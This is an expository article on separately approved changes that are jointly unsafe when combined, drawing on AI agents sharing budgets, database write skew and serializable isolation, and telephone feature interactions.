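# Individually approved agent changes that are jointly unsafe when combined

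## What it means for approved changes to be jointly unsafe

Changes to a shared system are jointly unsafe when each one alone keeps the system within its rules, but all of them together break a rule. Engineers encountered this problem in databases, telephone networks and stock markets long before AI agents existed. An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a step, carries it out with software tools, observes the result and plans again. These agents now edit code, spend money and reconfigure running services, and the organisations that deploy them often require approval before a change takes effect. The person or system that gives approval usually judges one change at a time.

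Suppose a team has a budget of 100, and two agents each ask to spend 60 on unrelated purchases. A check compares each request with the unspent balance, which is still 100 because neither agent has paid yet, and approves both. When both agents pay, the team has spent 120, even though an auditor reviewing each approval separately would find no mistake in either.

### Definitions

The team's spending record is the *shared state*, meaning data or a system that more than one agent can change. An *invariant* is a condition that the shared state must always satisfy, here that total spending does not exceed 100. Real systems have many invariants, and *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) gives the rule that a state is acceptable if and only if every invariant holds.

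A *proposal* is a change an agent asks to make to the shared state. The *approval check* is the test that software or a person uses to decide whether the proposal may take effect. A *snapshot* is a copy of the shared state at one moment. Agents and checks may both work from snapshots more often than their designers realise. In the example, both approvals relied on the same snapshot, a balance of 100.

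Under the scheme in *Authority at Commit Time* (2026), an agent may prepare a proposal from an old snapshot, but the proposal takes effect only if the data it depends on is still current when the proposal is checked. For example, a proposed purchase can go ahead if a colleague has edited the team calendar since the snapshot, but if a colleague has spent money, it needs another look first.

The failure can now be stated exactly. Let *s* be a state, let *I*(*s*) mean that the invariant holds in *s*, and let *A*(*s*) be the state that results from applying proposal *A* to *s*. Proposals *A* and *B* are jointly unsafe at *s* when

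*I*(*s*), *I*(*A*(*s*)) and *I*(*B*(*s*)) are all true, but *I*(*B*(*A*(*s*))) is false.

The amount spent so far, *s*, is 0, and each proposal adds 60. Either proposal alone brings *s* to 60, which is allowed, but both together bring it to 120, which isn't. The order doesn't affect a sum, but it can affect the result of other kinds of change. When it does, we have to specify the order in which the system applies them.

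Whether changes are jointly unsafe depends on the starting state. With a budget of 200, the same two requests are harmless. It also depends on the proposals rather than on who makes them, so one agent could submit both. Much of the literature makes the corresponding point about agents. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) concludes that safety is not compositional, meaning that a system can be unsafe even if every agent in it is safe. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources quotes Tiberio Caetano, chief scientist of the research organisation Gradient Institute, on the same point: "A collection of safe agents does not make a safe collection of agents."

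Approval can still work. A check that tested *B* against *A*(*s*), the state after the first purchase, would reject it. Whether a check can approve a proposal safely depends on how much information it has about the state, and *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) gives an exact condition. A check that keeps only a summary of the state can safely accept only proposals that are valid in every state with that summary. Heng's example is a budget of 20 command runs. If the summary records only whether any runs are left, the check can't distinguish ten left from one left, so it can safely approve only a request for a single run.

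The budget of 100 has the same defect, though it is less obvious. Before anything is spent, the balance is 100 whether or not another request for 60 has already been approved, yet a new request for 60 is valid only if none has. A check that subtracted approved amounts as well as paid ones would have rejected the second agent's request.

### Why checking every pair is not enough

Comparing each new proposal with every other pending one catches the two requests for 60, but it can miss a violation that only appears when three changes are combined. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time without approval and up to $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90. Each is under $100, and any two total $180, but all three total $270, which exceeds the daily cap.

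Checking larger groups doesn't solve the problem either. If each purchase is $25 under the same cap, any ten reach the limit exactly and an eleventh exceeds it, so checking every group of ten would miss the violation. For a sum, it's easy to keep a running total instead of checking groups, but some invariants have no such total.

Heng gives a case with three settings, *A*, *B* and *C*. The requirements are that *A* equals *B*, that *B* equals *C*, and that *A* differs from *C*. Suppose each requirement is a proposal to add a line to a shared specification, and the invariant is that somebody can still build what the specification describes. Any two of the lines can be satisfied together, but not all three, because the first two force *A* to equal *C*. Heng extends the construction to a ring of any length and shows that for every number *k* there is a set of requirements in which any *k* of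 them can hold together but the whole set can't.

There are exceptions. Heng draws on a result from database theory that pairwise agreement is enough when the pattern of who shares what with whom forms a tree. A planner that hands work to a coder, who hands it to a tester, is a tree. Three teams that each share an interface with the other two form a loop, so the guarantee no longer holds. Even a tree doesn't protect a shared budget, because the result applies to data that two agents both hold, and agents that each track only their own spending have no common data to compare.

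### Three routes to the failure

The first route is a *stale read*, in which an agent relies on a value that another agent has since changed. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, gives a hypothetical example. A company authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiations, the person in charge realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent, which checked its authority only at the start, closes a deal above the new limit. Lowering the limit was fine, and so was the purchase under the old limit. A similar problem in databases is write skew, in which two transactions read the same data, write different items and together break an invariant that each preserves on its own.

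Checking against the latest state doesn't always prevent this, because the proposal itself may be based on old data. Heng tested this on a benchmark in which an assistant and a simulated customer change different parts of one telephone service. In ten episodes, Heng changed a fact after the assistant had read it but before it acted. A conventional guard, which checked each action against current policy conditions, let the assistant act on the outdated fact all ten times. A guard that also checked whether everything the assistant had read was still current allowed none of these actions. Heng introduced the changes deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often they occur in practice. It does suggest that a guard has to record what the agent read earlier, such as a price it saw five turns before placing an order.

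An approval can go out of date in much the same way. In an insurance example from Kurady and colleagues, company policy refers any applicant with more than $250,000 of past losses to a manager. The check runs when the file shows $210,000 and correctly lets the application through. A later document adds a claim of $75,000, nobody repeats the check, and the company issues an automatic quote to an applicant with $285,000 of losses. Kurady and colleagues distinguish this from stale data because the figure was current when the check ran. The practical lesson is similar, though, because the approval remained in effect after the value that justified it had changed.

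The second route is a shared limit that many small changes use up. The three $90 purchases are an example. They exceed the daily cap even if the agent makes them one after another, with an up-to-date view of the accounts each time. If the check tests only whether a purchase is under $100, making it more accurate won't help, because it doesn't test the daily cap. Reid and colleagues describe the same pattern with a daily pool of credits for an online service. Each agent draws on the pool whenever its task needs credits, the pool runs out long before the reset, and every agent's work stops, including that of agents that used very little.

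One might expect agents to restrain themselves if they could see the total. Heng tried this with teams of three agents (a planner, an executor and a verifier) that shared an allowance of 20 command runs. Ordinary teams exceeded it in all five trials, with between 57 and 72 runs. Showing them the live count cut the median from 70 to 29, but four of the five teams still went over. When the surrounding software kept the count and refused the twenty-first run, every team stopped at 20. Five trials per condition with a single model is a small experiment, and another model might pay more attention to the counter. Still, the difference between displaying a limit and enforcing it is large here. (Dividing the allowance among the agents beforehand is another way to enforce it.)

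On the third route, the approved proposals are standing instructions that keep producing actions, and these rules react to each other. Reid and colleagues imagine a market with a few sellers, such as energy retailers, and many shopping agents that each move their user to the cheapest one. When one seller cuts its price slightly, a surge of customers arrives. That seller's pricing rule responds by raising the price, so the shopping agents all leave for the next cheapest seller, whose rule does the same. Each rule is sensible on its own, but together they can produce a cycle that nobody asked for.

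For a single purchase, a check only has to test the invariant on the resulting state. With two standing rules, it has to establish that the invariant holds in every state the rules go on to produce in response to each other, even though the state at approval may look normal. Keeping a better ledger works for budgets but helps little when rules trigger each other in a loop.

### Collusion and deliberate splitting

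Collusion can also turn acceptable-looking actions into a bad result, but it is a different problem. Reid and colleagues use the term for agents that coordinate to serve their own goals in a way the rules of their shared environment forbid. The standard case is sellers' pricing agents that settle on high prices, sometimes without exchanging a message, because each has learned that the others match its moves. Colluding agents gain from the combination, whereas the two agents that spent 60 each gained nothing from the overspend, and neither needed to know that the other existed. Kurady and colleagues likewise set aside the case in which an adversary splits a forbidden task into permitted pieces, where the difficulty is hostile intent.

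### Where agents met in mid-2026, and what approval could do

Changes can be jointly unsafe only if the agents share something, but the agents don't have to be in contact. This affects how common the problem could be. Reid and colleagues reported on 10 August 2026 that organisations had plenty of agents but rarely connected them on purpose. Coding tools were an exception, since they already started several worker agents on parts of one job. Customer-facing systems often had only one agent active at a time, with a simple hand-off to the next. But agents working for different people in the same organisation did come across each other through shared documents, calendars and codebases.

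These findings come from conversations with a selection of companies, including online marketplaces, insurers and financial firms, so they can't be used to estimate a rate. The paper also describes them as a snapshot of a fast-moving market. Even so, they show that a low count of deliberately connected agents is weak reassurance, because agents can share state without anyone thinking of them as a system, as when two people's agents edit the same codebase.

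Reid and colleagues treat approval checkpoints, which govern how much an agent may do without asking, as a feature of the software that runs the agent and turns the model's output into actions. They list human stop-points among the possible controls for commitments that are costly or hard to reverse, and accept that these reduce speed and scale.

Much of the report's discussion is about the reviewers. Repeated requests tire people until they approve by reflex, and people also come to trust automated output too readily. The report therefore suggests limiting each reviewer's load and slowing or pausing agents when requests pile up. It also suggests letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions, and planting known errors among the requests to measure how many the reviewers catch. Agents should obtain fresh authorisation for every privileged action, particularly after a delay.

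Fresh authorisation would have stopped the procurement agent in the $20,000 example. The other measures mostly help reviewers judge single requests, and an attentive reviewer who sees one request for 60 and a balance of 100 will still approve it. Sorting by risk could make a shared limit harder to protect, because a $90 purchase is the kind of action that an organisation would leave to an automated rule. Planted errors that are each wrong by themselves do not test whether reviewers notice combinations. An organisation would have to plant two requests that are acceptable separately but conflict to test that.

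Reid and colleagues also leave open whether agents could submit their plans for approval. This comes closer to addressing the problem, since a plan lists several changes together and a reviewer could add up the three purchases before the agent makes the first. It would help less with the two agents with 60 each, because their requests would be in separate plans, which may well go to different reviewers.

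## Write skew: two database transactions that each pass the check

This failure is best understood in databases, because researchers have worked out exactly when it can happen there and how to prevent it. A *transaction* is a group of reads and writes that a database treats as a unit. If it *commits*, all its writes take effect, and if it *aborts*, none do. Programmers often put the approval check inside the transaction, so the program reads the current data, tests a rule and writes only if the test passes.

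The standard example comes from *Serializable Isolation for Snapshot Databases* (Cahill, Röhm and Fekete, 2008). A hospital needs at least one doctor on call at all times. *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (Ports and Grittner, 2012) describes a version in which Alice and Bob are the only doctors on call, and both ask to go off call at about the same time. Each request runs the same program, which counts the doctors on call and removes the requester only if the count is at least two.

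| Step | Alice's transaction, *T*₁ | Bob's transaction, *T*₂ | On call, according to committed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts; reads both rows and counts 2 | | Alice and Bob |
| 2 | | Starts; reads both rows and counts 2 | Alice and Bob |
| 3 | Writes "off call" in Alice's row | | Alice and Bob |
| 4 | | Writes "off call" in Bob's row | Alice and Bob |
| 5 | Commits | | Bob |
| 6 | | Commits | Nobody |

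The program itself is correct. If the two transactions run one after the other, in either order, the second one counts a single doctor and makes no change. A programmer who tests one transaction at a time will never find a fault. The error occurs when the transactions overlap, because Bob's transaction still relies at step 6 on a count that became false at step 5.

### Why the database lets both transactions commit

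Many databases run transactions under *snapshot isolation*, which *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) defined. Each transaction reads from a snapshot of the data committed before it started, so it never reads another transaction's uncommitted changes. Under a rule called *first committer wins*, the database aborts a transaction at commit if it wrote any data that another transaction has also written and committed since the snapshot.

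That rule does prevent a common error. Suppose two transactions read a balance of 50, and one adds 20 while the other adds 10. Without the rule, the second write would replace the first, and the first deposit would be lost. Under snapshot isolation, the slower transaction aborts and can retry from the new balance.

In the hospital, though, *T*₁ writes Alice's row and *T*₂ writes Bob's, so the rule finds no conflict. *Making Snapshot Isolation Serializable* (Fekete, Liarokapis and colleagues, 2005) points out that the database compares only the items a transaction wrote, not the items it read. Each doctor's transaction depends on the other doctor's row but doesn't change it.

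This is the write skew mentioned in the previous section, and Berenson and colleagues gave it its name. The SQL standard of 1992 had described safe behaviour mainly through three errors to avoid: reading uncommitted data, getting a different value when reading the same item twice, and getting a different set of rows when repeating a search. On a strict reading, snapshot isolation avoids all three. Berenson and colleagues showed that it can still break an invariant, and they added a category for violations of a constraint that links two data items. The category contains write skew and *read skew*, in which a transaction reads one item before another transaction's update and a related item after it, and so gets a combination that never existed. Snapshot isolation rules out read skew but not write skew. In the shorthand of that paper, where r1[A] means that transaction 1 reads item A, w is a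 write and c a commit, the hospital's history is

r1[A] r1[B] r2[A] r2[B] w1[A] w2[B] c1 c2.

Fekete and colleagues describe the same problem with a married couple's two bank accounts, which hold 70 and 80. The bank lets either account go negative as long as the sum stays positive. Two withdrawals of 100, one from each account, both pass because each is checked against the total of 150. The accounts end at −30 and −20, for a sum of −50.

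Write skew is harder to prevent when it involves rows that don't exist yet. Suppose a company allows an employee at most eight hours of assigned work a day. Two transactions each find no assignments for an employee that day, and each inserts a five-hour assignment, bringing the total to ten. Locking the rows that the transactions read wouldn't prevent this, because there were no rows to lock.

Database companies accepted these risks because snapshot isolation is fast, since reads and writes never wait for each other. Oracle's database supplied snapshot isolation when a user asked for the "serializable" level, so the name didn't help users notice the risk. Fekete and colleagues observed write skew there. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, did the same as Oracle until release 9.1. *Aurora DSQL* (2026), which describes a current cloud database, reports that the database offers only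 snapshot isolation and acknowledges that write skew limits which business rules a transaction can enforce.

### Repairing the programs by hand

One fix is to make both transactions write the same item, so that the first-committer-wins rule aborts one of them. The hospital could store the number of doctors on call in a separate row and require every transaction that changes a doctor's status to update that row. Fekete and colleagues suggest this fix for the eight-hour limit, with a table holding each employee's total for each day. Programmers can also use a command that makes the database treat a read as a write. The Aurora DSQL team has found that customers who get such tools build correct applications.

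Ports and Grittner are less optimistic about leaving this to programmers. Someone has to consider each transaction together with every other transaction that might overlap it, and repeat this whenever a program changes. Grittner worked for the Wisconsin court system, whose database held warrant information in a schema of several hundred tables. More than 20 full-time programmers were writing new queries for it, and other software generated queries automatically, so it was not feasible to keep an analysis of all the combinations up to date. The two views are compatible if the difference is one of scale. A small team that knows its invariants can protect each one with a shared row, but a single new program that doesn't update the row brings the problem back.

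### Dependencies and the cycle between the doctors

Alternatively, the database can detect dangerous combinations without knowing the invariant. To do this, it must test whether a concurrent run is *serializable*, meaning that it gives the same result as running the same transactions one at a time in some order.

The test uses a *precedence graph*, also known as a dependency or serialization graph. Each committed transaction is a node, and an arrow from *T* to *U* means that *T* must come before *U* in any equivalent one-at-a-time order. Three kinds of dependency produce an arrow:

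- **Write-read (wr):** *T* writes a version of an item and *U* reads it.
- **Write-write (ww):** *T* writes a version of an item and *U* replaces it with the next version.
- **Read-write (rw):** *T* reads a version of an item and *U* writes the next version. *T* has to come first because it did not read *U*'s change.

If the arrows form a cycle, no order satisfies all of them and the run isn't serializable. If there is no cycle, following the arrows gives a valid order. The doctors' graph has two arrows:

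```
          rw: T₁ read Bob's row, T₂ changed it
      T₁ --------------------------------------> T₂
      T₁ <-------------------------------------- T₂
          rw: T₂ read Alice's row, T₁ changed it
```

Alice's transaction must come before Bob's because it counted Bob as on call, and Bob's must come before Alice's because it counted Alice as on call. Running the two transactions one at a time, in either order, therefore could not have produced this result.

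Searching the whole graph for cycles takes a lot of computation, but a result by Fekete and colleagues helps narrow the search. They proved that under snapshot isolation every cycle contains two consecutive read-write arrows, *T*₁ → *T*₂ → *T*₃, and that each arrow joins transactions that overlapped in time. *T*₁ and *T*₃ may be the same transaction, as they are in the doctors example.

The proof uses the fact that, under snapshot isolation, a write-read or write-write arrow can only start at a transaction that committed before the next one began. An arrow between overlapping transactions must therefore be read-write. In any cycle, let *T*₃ be the first transaction to commit, *T*₂ the one just before it in the cycle, and *T*₁ the one just before *T*₂. If *T*₂ and *T*₃ didn't overlap, *T*₂ would have committed before *T*₃ began, and *T*₃ wouldn't have been the first to commit. So they overlapped,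 and *T*₂ started before *T*₃ committed. If *T*₁ had committed before *T*₂ started, it would also have committed before *T*₃, so *T*₁ and *T*₂ must have overlapped too. The arrows from *T*₁ to *T*₂ and from *T*₂ to *T*₃ are therefore both read-write.

A cycle can be longer than the one in the doctors' example, and it can include a transaction that only reads. Ports and Grittner describe a business that files each receipt under the current batch number. Once a report has shown the total for a closed batch, that total should never change. One transaction reads the current batch number to file a receipt. Before it finishes, a second transaction closes the batch by increasing the number, and a third reports the closed batch's total. The first transaction then files its receipt under the old number, which makes the reported total wrong. Without the report, the other two transactions would be serializable,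 as if the receipt had been filed before the batch closed. Comparing the transactions two at a time would therefore miss the problem, as it did with the three purchases of $90.

### Three ways to make transactions serializable

The oldest general method is *two-phase locking*. A transaction locks each item before reading or writing it, and takes no new locks once it has released one. Several transactions can share a read lock, but a write lock excludes all other transactions. In the usual strict form, transactions hold their locks until they finish. Each doctor's transaction would take read locks on both rows, then wait for the other to release the row it needed to write. The database would detect this deadlock and abort one of them. The method is safe, but it is slow when many transactions read data that others are changing.

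*Optimistic concurrency control* lets transactions run without waiting. When a transaction tries to commit, the database checks whether everything the transaction read is still current. Bob's transaction would fail this check because Alice's row has changed. The commit-time check for AI agents described in the previous section uses the same idea.

Cahill and colleagues proposed a third method, *serializable snapshot isolation*, which uses the theorem about consecutive read-write arrows. Transactions run under ordinary snapshot isolation, but the database also records what each one reads. It uses these records to detect when one transaction has written something that an overlapping transaction read in an older version, without making either transaction wait. Each transaction has one flag for an incoming read-write arrow and another for an outgoing one. If both flags are set on the same transaction,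 the database aborts it or one of its neighbours. This prevents all cycles, because every cycle contains such a transaction.

Even after a transaction commits, the database must keep a record of what the transaction read until every overlapping transaction has finished. Otherwise a later write could complete a cycle undetected. These records can take a lot of memory when transactions run for a long time, and Ports and Grittner spent much of their effort limiting that memory use when they built the method into PostgreSQL 9.1.

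In the doctors' case, if Alice's transaction commits first, PostgreSQL aborts Bob's, which has both an incoming and an outgoing arrow. The application then runs Bob's transaction again. The retry starts from a new snapshot, counts one doctor and leaves Bob on call. PostgreSQL chooses which transaction to abort so that an immediate retry usually won't fail for the same reason.

#### False aborts and measured cost

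Two consecutive read-write arrows don't always belong to a cycle, so the method sometimes aborts a harmless transaction. In the receipts example, if the report read only the receipts and not the current batch number, the arrow from the closing transaction to the report would disappear, and the three transactions would be serializable in the order report, receipt, closing. But the two consecutive read-write arrows would remain, so the database would abort one of the transactions unnecessarily.

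Checking for complete cycles removes these false aborts. One method that does this cut aborts by up to 40% in a test designed to provoke them. Ports and Grittner considered using it but decided it wasn't worth the extra memory.

The method's effect on performance depends on the workload and the implementation. Cahill and colleagues added the method to Berkeley DB, a database that programs embed in their own code, and tested it with simulated bank transactions. When 20 threads ran short transactions that competed heavily for the same data, throughput was about ten times that of two-phase locking. With little competition, the method was 10–15% slower than snapshot isolation, mainly because of false aborts. Berkeley DB tracks whole pages of data rather than single rows, so transactions that touched different rows on one page appeared to conflict.

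Ports and Grittner found a smaller penalty in PostgreSQL. On a simulated auction site, snapshot isolation handled 435 requests per second and aborted 0.004% of transactions because of conflicts. The serializable method handled 422 and aborted 0.03%, while two-phase locking handled 208 and aborted 0.76%. On a business benchmark held entirely in memory, the serializable method was about 5% slower than snapshot isolation, and when disk speed was the limit, the two were indistinguishable. These are old measurements on small machines, and workloads with more conflicts would slow down more. Still, they suggest that a database can check all overlapping transactions without becoming ruinously slow.

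### Why serializable transactions preserve every invariant

The rule that the hospital needs a doctor on call isn't encoded in the database, but this scheme still protects it, along with any other rule that each transaction preserves by itself. Let *s*₀ be the starting state, *I* the invariant and *T*₁, …, *T*ₙ the transactions in the equivalent one-at-a-time order.

1. Because the run is serializable, it ends in the state *T*ₙ(…*T*₂(*T*₁(*s*₀))…).
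2. *I*(*s*₀) is true, and *I*(*s*) implies *I*(*Tᵢ*(*s*)) for every state *s* and every *i*, so *I* holds after *T*₁, then after *T*₂, and so on up to *T*ₙ.

The same argument applies to the transactions committed so far, so the invariant holds after every commit, not only at the end.

The second line contains the main assumption, that a transaction preserves the invariant from *every* valid state, not just the one somebody happened to check. The doctors' program meets this condition because it counts the doctors on call and does nothing if there is only one. The bare instruction "take Bob off call" doesn't meet it, because although it is harmless when two doctors are on call, it breaks the invariant when Bob is the only one.

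Running changes one at a time is therefore not enough. Suppose an administrator looks at the rota and approves both requests, and a program later applies the two changes without checking the rota again. Even if the database is serializable and applies them one after the other, nobody will be on call, whichever goes first. The two changes are jointly unsafe in the sense defined earlier. Repeating the check inside the transaction that makes each change prevents this.

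Ports and Grittner describe a related gap. If a user reads the batch number in one transaction and lists the receipts in another, the database has no record that the second step relied on the first, because it can't track information that a person or outside program keeps from an earlier transaction. Likewise, when someone reads the data separately and then approves a change, the database can't tell that the approval relied on that data.

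The proof also requires a valid starting state and that every transaction touching the relevant data run serializably. One program that uses a weaker setting to save time can break the invariant. The proof covers only rules that each transaction preserves when run alone, so a program with a missing or incorrect check can still break a rule under serializability.

### How often checks in application code fail

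Many programmers don't rely on serializable transactions. *Feral Concurrency Control* (Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2015) examined 67 open-source applications built with Ruby on Rails, a popular web framework. Together, the applications had about 1.77 million lines of code and 1,957 database tables. They contained 259 explicit transactions, compared with 9,986 *validations* and *associations*, which are rules that Rails checks in the application's own code. A validation might require every user name to be unique, and an association might require every order to belong to a customer who exists. Bailis and colleagues called these checks "feral" because they operate outside the database's control.

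Rails does run each validation inside a transaction, so the checks would be reliable if those transactions were serializable. By default they weren't. PostgreSQL and MySQL, two common choices for Rails applications, both started at weaker levels, and the researchers found no application that changed the setting. Two requests for the same user name could therefore each search the table, find nothing and insert a row. (Even the strictest setting wasn't a complete answer then: in March 2015 PostgreSQL's serializable level had a confirmed bug that could let duplicates through.)

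For each rule, Bailis and colleagues asked whether combining two separately valid changes could break it, a test known as invariant confluence. When applications only inserted data, 86.9% of the uses of built-in validations were safe without any coordination. Uniqueness checks accounted for much of the remaining 13.1%, which is the share that could fail if requests overlapped in the wrong way, not a failure rate. When applications also deleted data, the safe share fell to 36.6%, because one request might delete a customer while another was adding an order for the same customer.

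The researchers then provoked the failures in a test application by sending it many simultaneous requests. Rails' uniqueness check cut the number of duplicate records about tenfold, but roughly 700 still got through. *Feral Concurrency Control* concedes that real applications may have too little simultaneous activity for this to matter much, and that the checks may be "good enough" for many of them. The study didn't measure how often the failures happen in ordinary use, so the experiment shows only that the check is unreliable when many requests arrive at once.

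Low traffic gives only limited protection against these errors. Warszawski and Bailis (2017) showed in *ACIDRain* that attackers can exploit them by deliberately sending overlapping requests, so a shop whose customers' requests would almost never overlap by accident can still lose money to an attack. *Alone Together* (2017) cites incidents caused by weak isolation at live web services, including bitcoin exchanges.

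Other studies confirm that programmers still coordinate transactions by hand. *Ad Hoc Transactions in Web Applications* found such code in all eight of the popular applications it covered, and 71 of the 91 cases played critical roles. In *Developer's Responsibility or Database's Responsibility?*, Cheng, Han and colleagues collected 93 real concurrency bugs from database applications and traced their causes and fixes. A collection of known bugs can't give a failure rate either, but it does show that the problem occurs outside laboratories.

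The most recent evidence concerns code that language models write. In *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, Kalumin and Deshpande (2026) chose six rules for a university database, such as a limit of five advisees per instructor. For each rule, they asked Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra five times each to write the database commands for a change the rule affected. When the prompt didn't mention the rules, none of the 60 responses contained a check. When it listed all six, 55 of 60 did, but only one used serializable transactions with retries, the general solution in PostgreSQL.

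Kalumin and Deshpande inspected the commands but did not run them against each other, so these figures describe how the models wrote code and don't measure how much data the commands would have corrupted. Some responses tried to handle overlapping transactions. One locked seven of the database's eight tables to insert a single row, which is safe but stops almost everyone else from writing. Others locked only the instructor's row before counting the students. That protects the limit of five only if every other program takes the same lock, and another response to the same task was a plain update that didn't take it.

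## Telephone features that conflict when both are active

Serializable transactions prevent failures caused by overlap, but telephone engineers struggled for years with failures that occur without it. A *feature* is an addition to basic telephone service, such as call waiting or call forwarding. Features became possible in the 1960s, when computers began to control telephone switches (Zave, 1999, *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*). Different developers usually write them at different times. They usually test each one in isolation or with a single service, according to a review by Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002, *Feature Interaction*). *Feature interaction* is behaviour that appears only when two or more separately correct features are active together.

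### Two features that respond to the same event

Suppose Eli has both call waiting and call forwarding on busy, and a second call arrives while he is talking. Call waiting should let him answer the new call, but call forwarding should send it to another number. The switch can't do both, so one of the two features won't do what Eli signed up for.

Better programming of either feature won't remove this conflict, because the two specifications require different responses to the same event. Somebody has to decide which response Eli gets. The conflict is fairly easy to find, since both features are on the same line and a search for events with two responses would find it.

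Features on one line can also compete for equipment, as in the shared budget case. *Evaluation of a State-Based Model of Feature Interactions* (Au and Atlee, 1997) describes a switch that allocates one *bridge* to each line, a resource that lets the line support a second call. Call waiting needs the bridge to receive a second call, and three-way calling needs it to make one. A subscriber who has just accepted a waiting call therefore can't add a third person.

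### A blocked number reached through forwarding

Dana has *originating call screening*, which blocks her calls to any number on a list, and Frank's number is on the list. Eli no longer has call waiting, but he still forwards calls to Frank when his own line is busy.

1. Dana dials Eli. Screening looks up Eli's number, doesn't find it on the list and allows the call.
2. The call reaches Eli's line, which is busy.
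3. Forwarding sends the call to Frank, who answers.

Dana is now talking to someone her line was supposed to block, even though both features followed their specifications. Screening checked the number she dialled, and forwarding redirected the call away from a busy line. Au and Atlee point out that a subscriber can get round the block even more simply by forwarding her own phone to the forbidden number and then calling herself.

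Nothing here is out of date, since Eli's number is missing from the list at both step 1 and step 3. Each step finishes before the next one starts, so the locks and retries that would have kept a doctor on call make no difference. It also doesn't matter whether Dana or Eli turned on a feature first.

The case fits the definition of jointly unsafe changes if the shared state is the network's configuration, meaning which features are active on which lines. The invariant is that no subscriber can reach a number on her own screening list. It fails only when both features are active. Screening alone preserves it because Dana reaches only the numbers she dials, and forwarding alone preserves it trivially because nobody has a list.

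The proof that serializable transactions preserve an invariant applies only if each transaction preserves it from *every* valid state. Turning on forwarding fails this condition because it breaks the rule whenever a caller has blocked the new destination. An approval check that tests each feature only against its own specification would accept both features, even if it processed one request a day with current data. To catch the conflict, it would also have to test each new feature against the rules of the features already in place.

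Zave gives a version in which the recipient does the blocking. Frank blocks all calls from Dana. She calls Eli, whose forwarding feature passes the call to Frank. The feature gives Eli's number as the source, on the grounds that Eli is responsible for that part of the call. Frank's phone rings because the call appears to come from Eli.

A similar combination of email features can reveal someone's identity. Bob writes to Alice from an anonymous address, and a remailer forwards her replies to his real mailbox. He turns on an automatic reply when he goes on holiday, so Alice's next message triggers a response from his real address, and she learns who he is. In these examples, one feature enforces a rule about people by checking numbers or addresses, and another changes which person a number or address reaches.

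### Finding conflicts before release

Engineers who use formal methods begin by writing down exactly what properties each feature must satisfy. Calder and colleagues describe a common test for interaction, in which engineers take two features that each satisfy their own property and check whether a system with both features satisfies both properties.

*F*₁ ⊕ *F*₂ ⊨ *φ*₁ ∧ *φ*₂

If it doesn't, the features interact. *Model checking* can answer the question automatically by searching the reachable states of a system model for one that violates a property. Felty and Namjoshi (2003), in *Feature Specification and Automatic Conflict Detection*, specified features in temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens over time. They used existing model checkers to find features whose specifications contradict each other, given some axioms about the underlying system. The tools can also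 produce a scenario that shows the conflict for an engineer to examine.

Other researchers looked for general signs of trouble instead of using the properties. These signs included a deadlock, an endless loop or an event with two possible outcomes. The review suggests that this may be a better way to find unpredicted conflicts. However, Dana's call has none of those signs. It connects normally, and only somebody who knows about her list would consider it a failure.

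*A feature-interaction benchmark for IN and beyond* (Cameron, Griffeth and colleagues, 1993) gave researchers the common set of examples they needed to compare methods, and sorted the examples by cause. Au and Atlee tried their own tool on the benchmark's 23 interactions. They modelled each feature as a *state machine*, a list of states with the events that move the feature from one to another. The tool combined the machines and tested each state the combination could reach.

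It found 11 of the 23. Seven others involved services or features that the notation couldn't describe. One depended on timing, which the model left out. In that case, two people use automatic redial to reach each other, both features dial at the same moment, and each call reaches a busy line. The last four, including Dana's case, needed a check that Au and Atlee were still building.

The planned check tests the assumption, on which screening relies, that the system has screened everyone Dana is connected to. Forwarding connects Dana to Frank, but the system has screened only Eli, so the assumption is false and the tool can report a violation. The check works only if somebody writes the assumption down. A developer who tests screening alone has little reason to do so, because without forwarding a call reaches the person whose number was dialled.

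The searches also grow quickly. In one set of connected calls, the model had about 200 transitions with three-way calling, 1,000 with call waiting and over 5,000 with both. The two features hardly affected each other in that example, but the tool still had to check the many orders in which their steps could occur.

Researchers also held contests. *A feature interaction benchmark for the first feature interaction detection contest* (2000) describes the first, held in 1998, in which entrants had to use automated tools to find pairwise interactions in written requirements. The contest instructions, published as *Feature interaction detection contest of the Fifth International Workshop on Feature Interactions* (2000), gave the six contestants five months to analyse ten features. The organisers then added two more features, which raised the number of pairs from 45 to 66, and allowed about two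 weeks to analyse the enlarged set. The University of Stirling published the call for a second contest, which encouraged entrants to look for interactions among three features as well.

Calder and colleagues credited the contests with finding unexpected interactions but were less impressed by the rest of the evidence. Most case studies covered only a few experiments, on interactions the researchers already knew about. Few of the formal methods could search every state. Holzmann and Smith worked on a larger scale, using the model checker SPIN to verify parts of a commercial product, Lucent's PathStar access server. Telephone companies rarely disclosed their methods, so Calder and colleagues couldn't establish how much of the research the companies had adopted.

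According to the review, the formal work had greatly improved people's understanding of the problem, so the verdict that the field had failed is too simple. The work showed that a new feature nearly always changes the behaviour of the original service. This matters for approval because test results for the old system don't automatically carry over to the new one.

### Deciding which feature wins

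The simplest way to resolve a conflict is *precedence*, a fixed ranking of features. In Zave's example, each feature that handles a busy line has an action, a condition that enables it and a priority. The system carries out only the enabled action with the highest priority. If call waiting outranks forwarding, Eli can answer his second call and Frank's phone doesn't ring.

Without such a ranking, a developer who adds a feature with condition *E*₂ has to change the existing feature's condition from *E*₁ to "*E*₁ and not *E*₂". The interaction in this case is deliberate and useful, and Zave complains that most of the literature treats all interactions as bad.

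Manufacturers used similar methods. *Feature interaction arbitrator* (Manabe and Yabe, 1994), an NEC patent, describes a system that identifies and resolves interactions, such as those between call waiting and forwarding on busy. Cisco's *Feature Interactions* (2007), a chapter of a telephone switch manual, still had sections on feature precedence and on features that inhibit others.

Precedence alone doesn't fix Dana's call. Screening already runs first and handles Eli's number correctly, but it would have to run again on Frank's number after the call is forwarded.

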